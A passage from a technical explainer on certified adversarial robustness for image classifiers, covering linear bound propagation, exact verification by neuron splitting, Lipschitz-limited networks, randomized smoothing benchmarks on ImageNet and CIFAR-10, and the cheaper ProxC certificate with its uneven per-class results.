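On the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the upper lines are 0.5 × (x + ε) and 0.5 × (−x + ε). The x terms cancel, so these add up to ε. The lower lines add up to 0, so CROWN finds the exact range, 0 to ε. It is also exact on the 20-layer network that returns its input, because it works backward and multiplies the weight matrices together before calculating any range. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) notes that linear bound propagation has no error on a chain of linear functions.

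CROWN takes more computing. It needs l and u for every neuron before it can draw the lines, so it repeats the backward calculation for each layer in turn. For a network of m layers with n neurons each, the time grows as m² × n³. Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. On larger test networks, CROWN's certified radii were 19% to 26% bigger than those of Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives both lines the same slope. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh, using tangents and chords.

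Every lower slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can search for the slopes that give the best bound. Le and colleagues describe how α-CROWN runs this search by gradient descent, the procedure used to train networks. The search can stop at any point and the bound will still be valid.

Even with better lines, the bound can be too loose to certify a prediction that never changes. Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1, and a classifier answers "panda" as long as ReLU(x + y) + ReLU(x − y) stays below 2.5. The true maximum is 2, so the answer is always "panda". IBP gives a bound of 4 because it adds the two ReLUs' separate maximums of 2, even though x + y and x − y cannot both be 2. CROWN replaces the ReLUs with the upper lines 0.5 × (x + y + 2) and 0.5 × (x − y + 2), which add up to x + 2, so its bound is 3. Both bounds exceed 2.5, so neither method certifies the prediction.

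No choice of lines for the separate neurons can bring the limit below 3. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, call this the "convex relaxation barrier". Bounding several neurons jointly overcomes it but takes much more computation, so they did this only for a small set of neurons that seemed most problematic. With this method added, the existing verifier Marabou settled 49% more questions about digit classifiers in 17% less time.

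### Exact answers by splitting neurons

A complete verifier removes the bend in the ReLU by considering two cases, one in which the neuron is active (its input is positive) and one in which it is inactive (its input is negative). Within each case, the neuron is linear and needs no approximation. The last example has two neurons and therefore four cases:

| x + y | x − y | Output | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
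| Positive | Positive | 2x | 2 |
| Positive | Negative | x + y | 2 |
| Negative | Positive | x − y | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

The output never exceeds 2, so the prediction is certified.

A network with n ReLU neurons can have 2ⁿ cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. Its program, also called Reluplex, avoids checking nearly all of them. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, and searches for an input that violates the property being verified. It temporarily allows a neuron's output to differ from what the ReLU would give for its input, then corrects these mismatches one by one. It splits a neuron into two cases only after repeated corrections have failed. Many neurons never needed splitting, which shrank the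 search by a factor of ten or more.

Most later verifiers combine splitting with fast bounds, a strategy called branch and bound. The verifier first bounds the margin over the whole region. If the bound is above zero, the verifier stops. Otherwise it splits one neuron, bounds the margin in each half, discards any half where the bound is above zero, and splits the rest again. Tighter bounds let it discard more cases early, but Shmuel and Katz note that the number of cases still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

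Each split adds a condition, such as "this neuron's input z is at least zero", that CROWN's backward calculation cannot use directly. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) solved this by subtracting β × z from the quantity being bounded from below, where β is any number from zero up. Where z is at least zero, this never raises the value, so the bound stays valid. For example, suppose the quantity is x itself, which lies between −1 and 1, and the split requires x to be at least zero. Ignoring the split gives a lower limit of −1. Subtracting β × x with β = 1 leaves 0, which is the correct limit. The verifier tunes β along with the slopes α, so the combined method is called α,β-CROWN. It gives an exact answer if it runs to completion, and its bound is still sound if it is stopped early.

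Researchers commonly use complete verifiers to score networks after training. Gowal and colleagues gave an exact solver ten minutes per image. If it ran out of time, they tried a looser method, and if that also failed, they counted the image as vulnerable. Their reported certified accuracy can therefore be slightly too low but not too high.

### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some allowed input can push a ReLU network's output past a threshold is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions can be checked quickly, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all.

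The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can check this clause by computing 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)), which is 1 if the clause is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. A final neuron adds up the results for all n clauses, so the puzzle has a solution exactly when some assignment of 0s and 1s makes the network output n. A method that could always answer such questions about networks quickly could therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

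Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found errors in this proof and repaired them. For instance, network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so Katz and colleagues added neurons to keep each input close to 0 or 1, but those neurons also allow 0.5. The repaired theorem is stronger than the original because it shows that the problem remains NP-complete even for a network with one hidden layer and one output. The problem becomes easy only if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because then the number of cases is also limited and each case is an ordinary linear program.

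The theorem concerns the worst-case network, and trained networks can be much easier to verify. Gowal and colleagues describe earlier work by Xiao and colleagues that penalized neurons whose range straddles zero during training, since fewer such neurons mean fewer splits. Networks trained with IBP are also easier to verify. Even so, Kaulen and colleagues report that today's verifiers often can't solve hard cases with a reasonable amount of computing.

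### Lipschitz certificates

If a network's scores, taken together as a vector, can move by at most L for every unit the input moves, L is a Lipschitz constant of the network. With both distances measured in the ℓ2 norm, an input with a given margin has a certified radius of

radius = margin / (√2 × L).

The √2 appears because the margin depends on two scores. If the score vector moves by a distance d, the margin shrinks most when the top score falls by d/√2 and the second-highest score rises by d/√2, a total loss of √2 × d. The classifier that gives "panda" 5.0 and "gibbon" 4.2 has a margin of 0.8, so its certified radius is 0.57 if L = 1 and 0.057 if L = 10. The scores come from a single run of the network, so the certificate requires almost no extra computation.

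A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless L is also small. Brau and colleagues compared two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A network with L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34 under the formula.

### Why ordinary networks get useless Lipschitz bounds

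The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. A ReLU has a constant of 1. A chain of layers can stretch a vector by no more than the product of the layers' constants, so that product is a valid L for the whole network.

For an ordinary network, this product is usually far too large, because it is exact only if each layer most stretches the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose a layer triples a and divides b by 3, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 9. Ten such pairs give a product of about 3.5 billion, and a margin of 0.8 would then certify a radius of less than a billionth.

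Training can reduce the product of the layer constants. Le and colleagues added a penalty on this product to the training loss of a network that reconstructs images sent over a wireless link, which cut the product from 215.6 to 25.5. The best provable limit on the average pixel error fell from above 1 to 0.08. The pixels were scaled from 0 to 1, so a limit above 1 guaranteed nothing.

### Orthogonal layers

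An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, so its spectral norm is 1, and multiplying the norms of any number of orthogonal matrices also gives 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) explain in *LipNeXt* that this makes the product bound tight, because no layer shrinks a direction that another has stretched. The layer that turned (a, b) into (0.71(a + b), 0.71(a − b)) is orthogonal, so the product bound for twenty of them is 1, which is correct, whereas IBP was off by a factor of 1,024.

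Ordinary training would quickly spoil this property, because each update nudges the weights in a direction that takes no account of it. Brau and colleagues sort the remedies by where they impose the constraint:

- *In the loss.* A penalty grows as the weight matrix moves away from being orthogonal. This is simple but only approximate, so L ends up close to 1 instead of exactly 1.
- *In the weights.* Training adjusts free parameters, and a fixed formula converts them into an orthogonal matrix. In two dimensions, for example, training might adjust an angle, and the formula would build the matrix that rotates by that angle. Most work on Lipschitz-limited networks takes this route, at the cost of running the formula throughout training.
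- *In the training algorithm.* Each update moves the weights along the surface formed by all orthogonal matrices and never leaves it. LipNeXt takes this approach.

Convolutions, the layers that slide a small filter across an image, are harder to constrain. Hu and colleagues proved that a filter acting on a single channel, with the image edges wrapped around, preserves length only if it has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels sideways or up and down, and learns only the orthogonal matrices that mix the channels.

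The activation function also affects how tight the product bound is. The network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but each of its two linear layers has a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 lowers the bound to 1, but the network then computes only half the absolute value. GroupSort, an activation that sorts small groups of neurons by value, avoids this problem. The first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, GroupSort puts the larger one first, and the last layer multiplies the difference by 1/√2. The result is exactly the absolute value, and every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

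### Training for margin

A network with L = 1 has a valid certificate for every prediction, but nearly all the radii are close to zero unless the network is trained for large margins. The usual training loss falls as margins grow but sets no target margin, and the limit on L prevents training from lowering the loss by simply scaling up the weights.

Several losses therefore build in a target radius ε. One penalizes the network whenever the margin falls below √2 × L × ε. Another subtracts that amount from the correct class's score before computing the usual loss, so the correct class needs a larger lead. GloRo adds an extra "don't know" class, whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 × L × ε. Suppose L = 1 and the scores are 5.0 for "panda" and 4.2 for the runner-up. With a target radius of 0.5, "don't know" gets 4.91, so "panda" still has the highest score and the image is certified.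 With a target of 0.6, "don't know" gets 5.05, so the image isn't certified at that radius. The network learns to avoid the extra class through ordinary classification training.

Because the Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the scores can vary, larger margins on some images mean smaller margins on others. Brau and colleagues describe newer losses that stop rewarding increases in a margin once it exceeds the target, which leaves more room to improve the margins on other images.

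### What each method demands of the network

| Method | Requirements | Work to certify one input | Usual norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Any classifier that copes with noise | Typically 100,000 runs | ℓ2 |
| IBP | A range rule for every layer, and training on the bound | About two runs | ℓ∞ |
| Linear relaxation | Two bounding lines for every activation | A backward calculation for each layer | Any |
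| Complete verification | Usually ReLU-like activations, few of them undecided | Up to 2ⁿ cases for n neurons | ℓ∞ |
| Lipschitz-limited network | A known constant for every layer, and training for margin | One run | ℓ2 |

Every method except randomized smoothing needs a rule for each kind of layer, and a missing rule can force a redesign. Le and colleagues wanted to certify a decoder with two kinds of layer that existing verifiers did not support. One was a variant of the ReLU with a learned slope for negative inputs. Replacing it with a plain ReLU would have lowered image quality by up to 2.2 decibels, so they worked out new bounding lines for it. The other was a layer that enlarges images. They replaced it with a simpler equivalent and retrained the network, which lowered quality by at most 0.35 decibels.

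Lipschitz methods face a bigger obstacle in attention, the central operation of the transformers behind modern language models. Attention replaces each vector in a sequence, called a token, with a weighted average of transformed copies of all the tokens. The weights come from multiplying tokens by one another, so a change in the input alters both the vectors being averaged and their weights.

Standard attention has no Lipschitz constant, as an example with two tokens and no learned weights shows. The tokens are single numbers, a and b. The new value of the first token is an average of a and b, weighted in proportion to e^(a×a) and e^(a×b). At a = 0, the weights are equal and the output is b/2. Raising a slightly shifts weight toward b, and the output rises at a rate of 0.5 + b²/4. That rate is 1.5 for b = 2, about 100 for b = 20 and about 10,000 for b = 200. Because b can be arbitrarily large,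 no single number L bounds the rate for all inputs.

Researchers have built variants of attention that have a Lipschitz bound. One replaces the dot product of two tokens with the squared distance between them, but its bound grows with sequence length. LipsFormer, a Lipschitz-limited transformer for images, uses a scaled cosine similarity instead of the dot product and changes the normalization layers and the shortcuts between layers. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has yet been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

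## How large are the guarantees, and what do they cost?

Between 2018 and 2022, the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 rose from 16% to 71%. The protection this gives depends on what an attacker can do to an image within that radius.

### What a radius means in pixels

ImageNet classifiers usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 150,528 numbers in total. An ordinary image file stores each number as one of 256 brightness levels, so one brightness step is 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who spreads an ℓ2 budget R evenly over n numbers can change each one by R/√n. With R = 0.5 and n = 150,528, that is 0.0013, about a third of a brightness step.

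An image file can't store a change of a third of a brightness step. An attacker who has to submit an ordinary file could instead change 16,256 of the image's numbers, about 11% of them, by one step each. The same budget also allows much larger changes to a small part of the picture. The table shows how many steps each affected number can move.

| Part of the image changed | ℓ2 radius 36/255 | ℓ2 radius 0.5 | ℓ2 radius 1.0 | ℓ2 radius 3.0 |
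|---|---|---|---|---|
| One color value of one pixel | 36 | 127 | 255 | Full range |
| One whole pixel | 21 | 74 | 147 | Full range |
| A patch of 10 by 10 pixels | 2.1 | 7.4 | 15 | 44 |
| The whole image | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 2.0 |

A certificate at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers a change of half the brightness range in one color value, but not a change of one step (1/255) in every value, which has an ℓ2 norm of 1.52. The usual ℓ∞ benchmark on ImageNet allows every value to change by 4/255. An attacker who uses the full allowance makes a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 6.1, twelve times the certified radius. The perturbation that made a classifier label a panda as a gibbon had an ℓ2 norm of about 2.7.

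The same ℓ2 radius allows more change per pixel on a smaller image. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 can change each one by 2.3/255. A perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 has an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.43, and one within 8/255 has a norm of at most 1.74.

### Smoothing on ImageNet

The table below shows published ImageNet results for smoothed classifiers, collected by Carlini and colleagues, whose own method is in the last row. Each cell gives a model's certified accuracy, with its clean accuracy in parentheses. Each group tried several noise levels and reported the best one for each radius, so one row can combine several models.

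| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDP (2018) | 16% (33%) | – | – | – |
| Standard smoothing (2019) | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (44%) | 12% (44%) |
| Denoised smoothing (2020) | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) | – | – |
| Ensembles of smoothed networks (2022) | 57.0% (65.6%) | 44.6% (57.0%) | 28.6% (44.6%) | 21.2% (38.6%) |
| Diffusion denoised smoothing (2022) | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

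Diffusion denoised smoothing raised the figure at 0.5 by 14 points without any new training. Carlini and colleagues joined two public models. One was a diffusion model with 552 million parameters, and the other was BEiT, an image classifier with 305 million parameters that gets 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures right. Each vote takes four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise of strength σ to the image.
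2. Rescale the noisy copy to match what the diffusion model saw in training.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate and count the answer as one vote.

The rescaling works because a diffusion model trains on mixtures of the form √α × image + √(1 − α) × noise, where α falls from 1 toward 0 as noise is added. A noisy copy in randomized smoothing has the form image + σ × noise. Multiplying it by √α gives the diffusion model's mixture exactly when σ² = (1 − α)/α, so every σ has a matching α. Diffusion models scale pixels from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, which doubles every distance, so noise with σ = 0.5 on the usual scale becomes σ = 1.0. The matching α is 0.5, so step 2 multiplies the noisy copy by √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

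A diffusion model generates a picture over hundreds of steps, each of which removes some noise and adds a little fresh noise. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a single step gives better accuracy because the model has all the available information about the original picture at the first step, and the fresh noise in later steps can only destroy some of it. Running many steps also forces the denoiser to decide how to fill in the missing detail, which is part of the classifier's job.

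The noise reduces accuracy even when nobody attacks. BEiT's accuracy falls from 88.6% to 82.8% at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1.0. Part of the method's lead comes from training its models on more images than most of the rivals it was compared with. The test used 1,000 images, so each figure could be off by about three points in either direction by chance, far less than the lead at 0.5.

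Diffusion denoised smoothing loses its lead at larger radii. At a radius of 3.0, it certified 13.1% of images, while the ensembles certified 21.2%. A certificate against a perturbation as large as the panda's would need a radius of about 2.7, and no method in the table certifies as many as a third of the images at 2.0.

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 2% for PixelDP to 43% for standard smoothing and 65.5% for diffusion denoised smoothing with extra training of the classifier, which had a clean accuracy of 91.2%. With more noise, the same system certified 35.5% at a radius of 1.0, and its clean accuracy was 81.5%. In 2019, a smoothed classifier trained on adversarial examples and extra data had already certified 39.6% at that radius, but its clean accuracy was only 62.2%.

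Some newer research on smoothing tries to do well at many radii with one system. Sun and colleagues built a two-stage system that chooses the noise for each image. They reported ImageNet gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 over earlier methods that also choose the noise per image.

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combined Lipschitz-limited layers with random noise inside the network. Their best ImageNet figures are 55.6% at a radius of 0.5 and 41.1% at 1.0, both below the 2022 results. However, their comparison table may contain an error. It lists standard smoothing at 36.8% for a radius of 0.5 and 28.7% for 0.75, almost exactly the figures that Carlini and colleagues list for radii of 1.0 and 1.5, so the radii in at least those rows seem to be half what they should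 be. If the new method's row has the same error, its results are better than they look, but the table alone isn't enough to tell.

### Lipschitz networks on ImageNet

Lipschitz-limited networks have much lower certified accuracy on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt, the largest such network so far, at radius 36/255 (0.14), the usual choice for Lipschitz networks, and at radius 1.0, a common choice in smoothing papers. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

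| Network | Parameters | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet, with generated training images | 86 million | 52.3%, 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

The two LipNeXt columns come from separately trained networks, each with a maximum training radius 1.5 times the test radius. A user who wants certificates at radius 1.0 therefore has to accept 41.0% clean accuracy instead of 57.0%.

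At a radius of 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only half a point higher than BRONet's, though LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many parameters. But BRONet trained on extra images generated by a diffusion model, which LipNeXt did not use on ImageNet. The gain is clearer at a radius of 1.0, where LipNeXt beats LiResNet by eight points and has more than twice its clean accuracy.

Hu and colleagues also tested how certified accuracy grows with network size, using 400 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and a radius of 1.0. Making a 32-layer network four times wider raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Going from 8 to 32 layers raised it from 22.4% to 26.2%, but going to 128 layers raised it only to 26.8%. Doubling the full model from one to two billion parameters added only 0.9 points at a radius of 36/255 and 1.3 points at a radius of 1.0.

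On CIFAR-10, a 2021 Lipschitz network reached 74.6% clean accuracy and 61.4% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with generated images, reached 92.7% and 81.7%. Much of that progress came from the extra images and larger networks, since a bigger version of the 2021 design trained with generated images reaches 77.7% certified accuracy. Without generated images, increasing LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but not on new ones.

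At a radius of 1.0 on ImageNet, diffusion denoised smoothing certifies 54.3% of images with a clean accuracy of 77.1%, while LipNeXt certifies 22.4% with a clean accuracy of 41.0%. The comparison somewhat favors the smoothed system because it used models trained on more data, whereas LipNeXt was trained only on ImageNet. The smoothed system runs the classifier thousands of times per image and allows a 0.1% chance of a false certificate.

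### Certificates against ℓ∞ changes

Most ℓ∞ results come from networks trained with interval bounds (IBP), which are tested mainly on CIFAR-10 at perturbation limits of 2/255 and 8/255. These results are hard to compare because every method has settings that trade clean accuracy against certified accuracy, and most papers publish only one setting. If one paper reported 80% clean and 63% certified accuracy and another reported 79% and 64%, readers could not tell which method was better.

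Kaulen and colleagues searched for the full range of good trade-offs between standard and certified accuracy for each of four methods, all on the same seven-layer convolutional network. For each method and perturbation limit, they ran an automatic search that tried 100 combinations of settings, three times over. They measured certified accuracy with fast bounds and kept every combination that no other combination beat on both measures. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on a selection of those combinations, for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

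The table shows clean and certified accuracy for each method. Where Kaulen and colleagues listed two settings, the table gives the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Method | 2/255: clean | 2/255: certified | 8/255: clean | 8/255: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2% | 56.0% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% | 60.9% | 52.5% | 34.4% |
| SABR | 80.2% | 64.4% | 54.9% | 35.0% |
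| MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |

At 2/255, the newer methods that mix interval bounds with attacks are clearly better, and the best certified accuracy has risen from about 53% for a 2021 version of IBP to 64.5%. At 8/255, all four methods end up near 35%, which the 2021 version had already reached. Kaulen and colleagues describe progress at larger limits as stalled, with older methods still among the best. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is also poor at 8/255, at about 50% compared with about 95% for a standard network.

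These figures are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by their score on the test images, as is common in the field. They call this practice "clearly problematic" and repeated the search with images held out from the training set. The held-out search gave worse trade-offs for every method at a limit of 2/255, and almost always at 8/255. Earlier papers that tuned on the test images must therefore have overstated their results too.

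Other datasets show similar trade-offs. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 64-by-64-pixel images in 200 classes, better settings alone raised the best certified accuracy at 1/255 from 27.7% to 30.7%, with a clean accuracy of about 40%. On handwritten digits at 0.3, IBP reaches 94.0% certified accuracy, up from about 92% in 2018, and newer methods do no better. Kaulen and colleagues suspect that accuracy on this benchmark can't go much higher.

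Attacks on the same kinds of network give an upper limit on their robust accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with settings from earlier papers and attacked them. At 8/255, the MTL-IBP network classified 54.3% of clean images correctly and 38.1% under attack. The original paper certified 35.4% with those settings, so the true robust accuracy of such a network is probably between 35% and 38%, and better proofs could add at most about three points to the certified figure. At 2/255, the gap is wider, with 68.8% correct under attack and 63.2% certified.

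Smoothing can also compete at 2/255, although its certificates are for the ℓ2 norm. Any ℓ∞ change of at most 2/255 to a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm below 0.5, so the diffusion-based classifier with 65.5% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also certifies at least 65.5% at 2/255. That is slightly more than the best network in the table, and the classifier's clean accuracy is also higher, at 91.2% compared with 79.9%. However, the smoothed system is much larger, used extra training data and needed 100,000 noisy copies per image. The approach fails at 8/255, which would require an ℓ2 radius of 1.74. Even with more noise, the system certifies only 35.5% at a radius of 1.0.

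### Running cost

The older smoothing papers use 10,000 to 100,000 noisy copies of an image to certify it. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 for each ImageNet image and 100,000 for each CIFAR-10 image. Their system processed 825 CIFAR-10 copies per second on an A100, a data-center GPU, so one certificate took about two minutes.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* includes timings for standard smoothing with 100,000 copies of each image. An A100 GPU took 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image and 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. Small devices take far longer because they can process few copies at once. A Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras, took 91.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with the same type of network. A Raspberry Pi 4 took 690.9 seconds, even with SqueezeNet, a network designed to be small.

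Those figures are for computing a radius. A smoothed classifier needs only about 50 to 100 copies to give an answer. Skipping the radius doesn't make its answers less robust, but the operator then doesn't know which ones are certified. At the usual radii, 2,000 copies can also be enough for certification. If 1,950 of them are used for the certificate, a unanimous vote still gives a radius of about 2.7σ. With 2,000 copies, a ResNet-50, a common mid-sized network, certified 47.6% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, close to the 49% in the original 2019 results.

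Better statistical methods can also reduce the time. A 2024 method by Voráček checks the evidence as the votes come in instead of waiting for a fixed number. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that Voráček's method cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds, while certified accuracy at radius 0.5 stayed almost the same (45.6% compared with 45.4%).

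The new method in the same paper is faster still, at 10.8 seconds, but its results are not certificates in the usual sense. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the image, calculates how noise would spread through that approximation, and samples votes from the result. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, the paper reports 81.1% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 for a network trained without noise. When standard smoothing ran real noisy copies through a network trained the same way, the vote was right on only 8.4% of the images, even at radius 0. The approximate votes therefore differ greatly from the real ones, and the theorem's guarantee applies only to the real ones.

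Lipschitz networks avoid this overhead because one pass gives both the answer and the radius, but the network itself can be large. The largest version of LipNeXt has two billion parameters and takes 17.8 minutes to go through the ImageNet training set once on a machine with eight H100 GPUs, compared with 5.3 minutes for the much smaller LiResNet.

IBP-type networks certify some images with very little computation, but most published figures depend on a complete verifier. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying the MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced this to 208 hours without changing which trade-offs were best.

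### A cheaper certificate with a weaker guarantee

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) proposed ProxC, a way to keep smoothing's robustness without most of its computation. It replaces the long vote with a quick test that approves or rejects each prediction. The test will sometimes approve a prediction that an attacker can change, but ProxC limits how often this happens on average.

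Setting up the test takes a few hundred unlabeled images like those the system will process in use. The operator runs standard smoothing on each image at the chosen radius to see whether it gets a certificate. The operator then adds noise to each image once, runs the network on the noisy copy, and records the network's confidence in its answer. Only images that fail to get a certificate can lead to a false approval, so the test's threshold is the lowest confidence at which few enough of them would pass.

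The number of uncertified images that may pass depends on the radius, because an attacker can make false approvals more common. As with a runner-up's votes in randomized smoothing, an attacker at distance r can raise a pass rate of q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). Zargarbashi and colleagues usually tolerate 5% false approvals and use σ = 0.5, so at a radius of 0.25 the pass rate on unattacked images must stay below 1.6%. The method counts one extra failure as a precaution, so with 500 images at most seven uncertified ones may pass. At a radius of 0.5 the limit is 0.41%, which allows one. At 0.75 it is about 0.08%, which is too low to establish with 500 images even if none pass, so the test approves nothing.

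In use, the system labels an image by taking a vote over 50 noisy copies and runs one more copy for the test, for a total of 51 passes. The table compares it with other methods on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14.

| Method | Passes per image | Certified accuracy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard smoothing, ResNet-50 | 2,000 | 56.1% | Every image, with 99.9% probability |
| ProxC, same network | 51 | 48.5% | At most 5% false approvals on average |
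| LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters | 1 | 41.2% | Every image, with certainty |

Zargarbashi and colleagues stress that the comparison with LipNeXt is indirect because the guarantees and the networks differ. ProxC also loses more certified accuracy at larger radii. At a radius of 0.5 with the ResNet-50, standard smoothing certified 47.6% of images and ProxC certified 28.0%.

An operator who doesn't want to lose certificates can run the full vote whenever the quick test rejects an image. At a radius of 0.14, this takes 829 passes per image on average, about 2.4 times fewer than always running the full vote. At 0.5, the test rejects 75% of images, so the average rises to 1,512 passes, only a quarter fewer than the full vote. The operator can also use more computing during setup, with 20,000 noisy copies per calibration image. With a denoiser and a vision transformer, this raised the share of approved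 images at 0.5 from about 38% to 50% and gave usable results at 0.75, while still taking 51 passes per image.

The weaker guarantee limits where ProxC makes sense. With standard smoothing, the 0.1% chance of a false certificate applies to each image separately. ProxC's 5% error limit applies to the average over all the images the system receives, so the test could be wrong nearly every time on one rare kind of image and still stay under the limit. The 5% is also a share of all images, so the error rate among approved images can be higher.

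The average holds only if the unattacked images are like those used for the setup. An attacker who can choose which images to submit, as well as how to alter them, can break that assumption. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest ProxC for tasks that can tolerate some mistakes, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs deserve the full vote.

Their experiments also show how often a certificate applies to a wrong answer. With the transformer at a radius of 0.25, standard smoothing certified 79.0% of the images, but only 55.2% were both certified and correct, so almost a quarter had a guarantee that the system would keep giving the wrong label. This share may be unusually high, since the system got only about 59% of images right at radius 0, compared with 77.1% for Carlini and colleagues at the same noise level.

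### Uneven results across classes

An average can hide large differences between classes. Zargarbashi and colleagues broke down ProxC's results on CIFAR-10 by class, averaging over 500 random choices of setup images. The table shows results for some classes at a radius of 0.12. Here, a false approval means approving an image that standard smoothing failed to certify.

| Class | Images approved | False approvals, share of all images | False approvals, share of approvals |
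|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 67.7% | 3.4% | 5.0% |
| Ship | 66.0% | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Dog | 35.0% | 2.1% | 6.0% |
| Deer | 25.4% | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Cat | 23.0% | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| All ten classes | 47.0% | 2.8% | 6.0% |

The test approves almost three times as many automobiles as cats, and an approval for a cat is more than twice as likely to be false. The gap grows with the radius, and at 0.25 the test approves 54.7% of automobiles but only 7.9% of cats. These figures count all approvals, including those with wrong labels, and come from one network and one quick test, so they don't show how much clean accuracy each class loses under other certified defenses.

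On ImageNet, 4.3% of images in the 100 worst classes were false approvals at a radius of 0.12, compared with none in the 100 best. Sorting classes by their results exaggerates this gap because some classes land at the extremes by luck, but the CIFAR-10 results are similarly uneven across classes without sorting.

An operator could set a separate threshold for each class, but each class would need its own setup images. At a radius of 0.25 with a 5% tolerance, a threshold needs at least 62 images. The 1,000 ImageNet classes would therefore need at least 62,000 images, each with a full smoothing run.

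## Why are the guarantees so small?

Certified accuracy can be low for three reasons. The proof may be loose and miss robustness that the network has. The network may have little robustness to prove. Or the task may rule out any classifier that is both accurate and robust at the chosen radius.

Attacks help show whether a guarantee is small because the proof is loose or because the network is fragile. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the best networks' certified accuracy is only about three percentage points below their accuracy under attack, so better proofs for those networks would gain little. Most of the shortfall comes from the networks themselves, which classify only about half of the clean images correctly. But researchers trained those networks to suit a loose proof method, so the looseness still limits the results through training. The evidence that the task itself prevents larger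 guarantees is much weaker, at least at the radii in common use.

### Smoothing needs more noise in higher dimensions

Spread evenly over d input values, an ℓ2 radius R allows a change of only R/√d to each, so a smoothing certificate covers an ℓ∞ radius of R/√d and no more. To certify an ℓ∞ limit ε, smoothing therefore needs R = ε√d. Since R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA), the noise must be

σ = ε√d / Φ⁻¹(pA).

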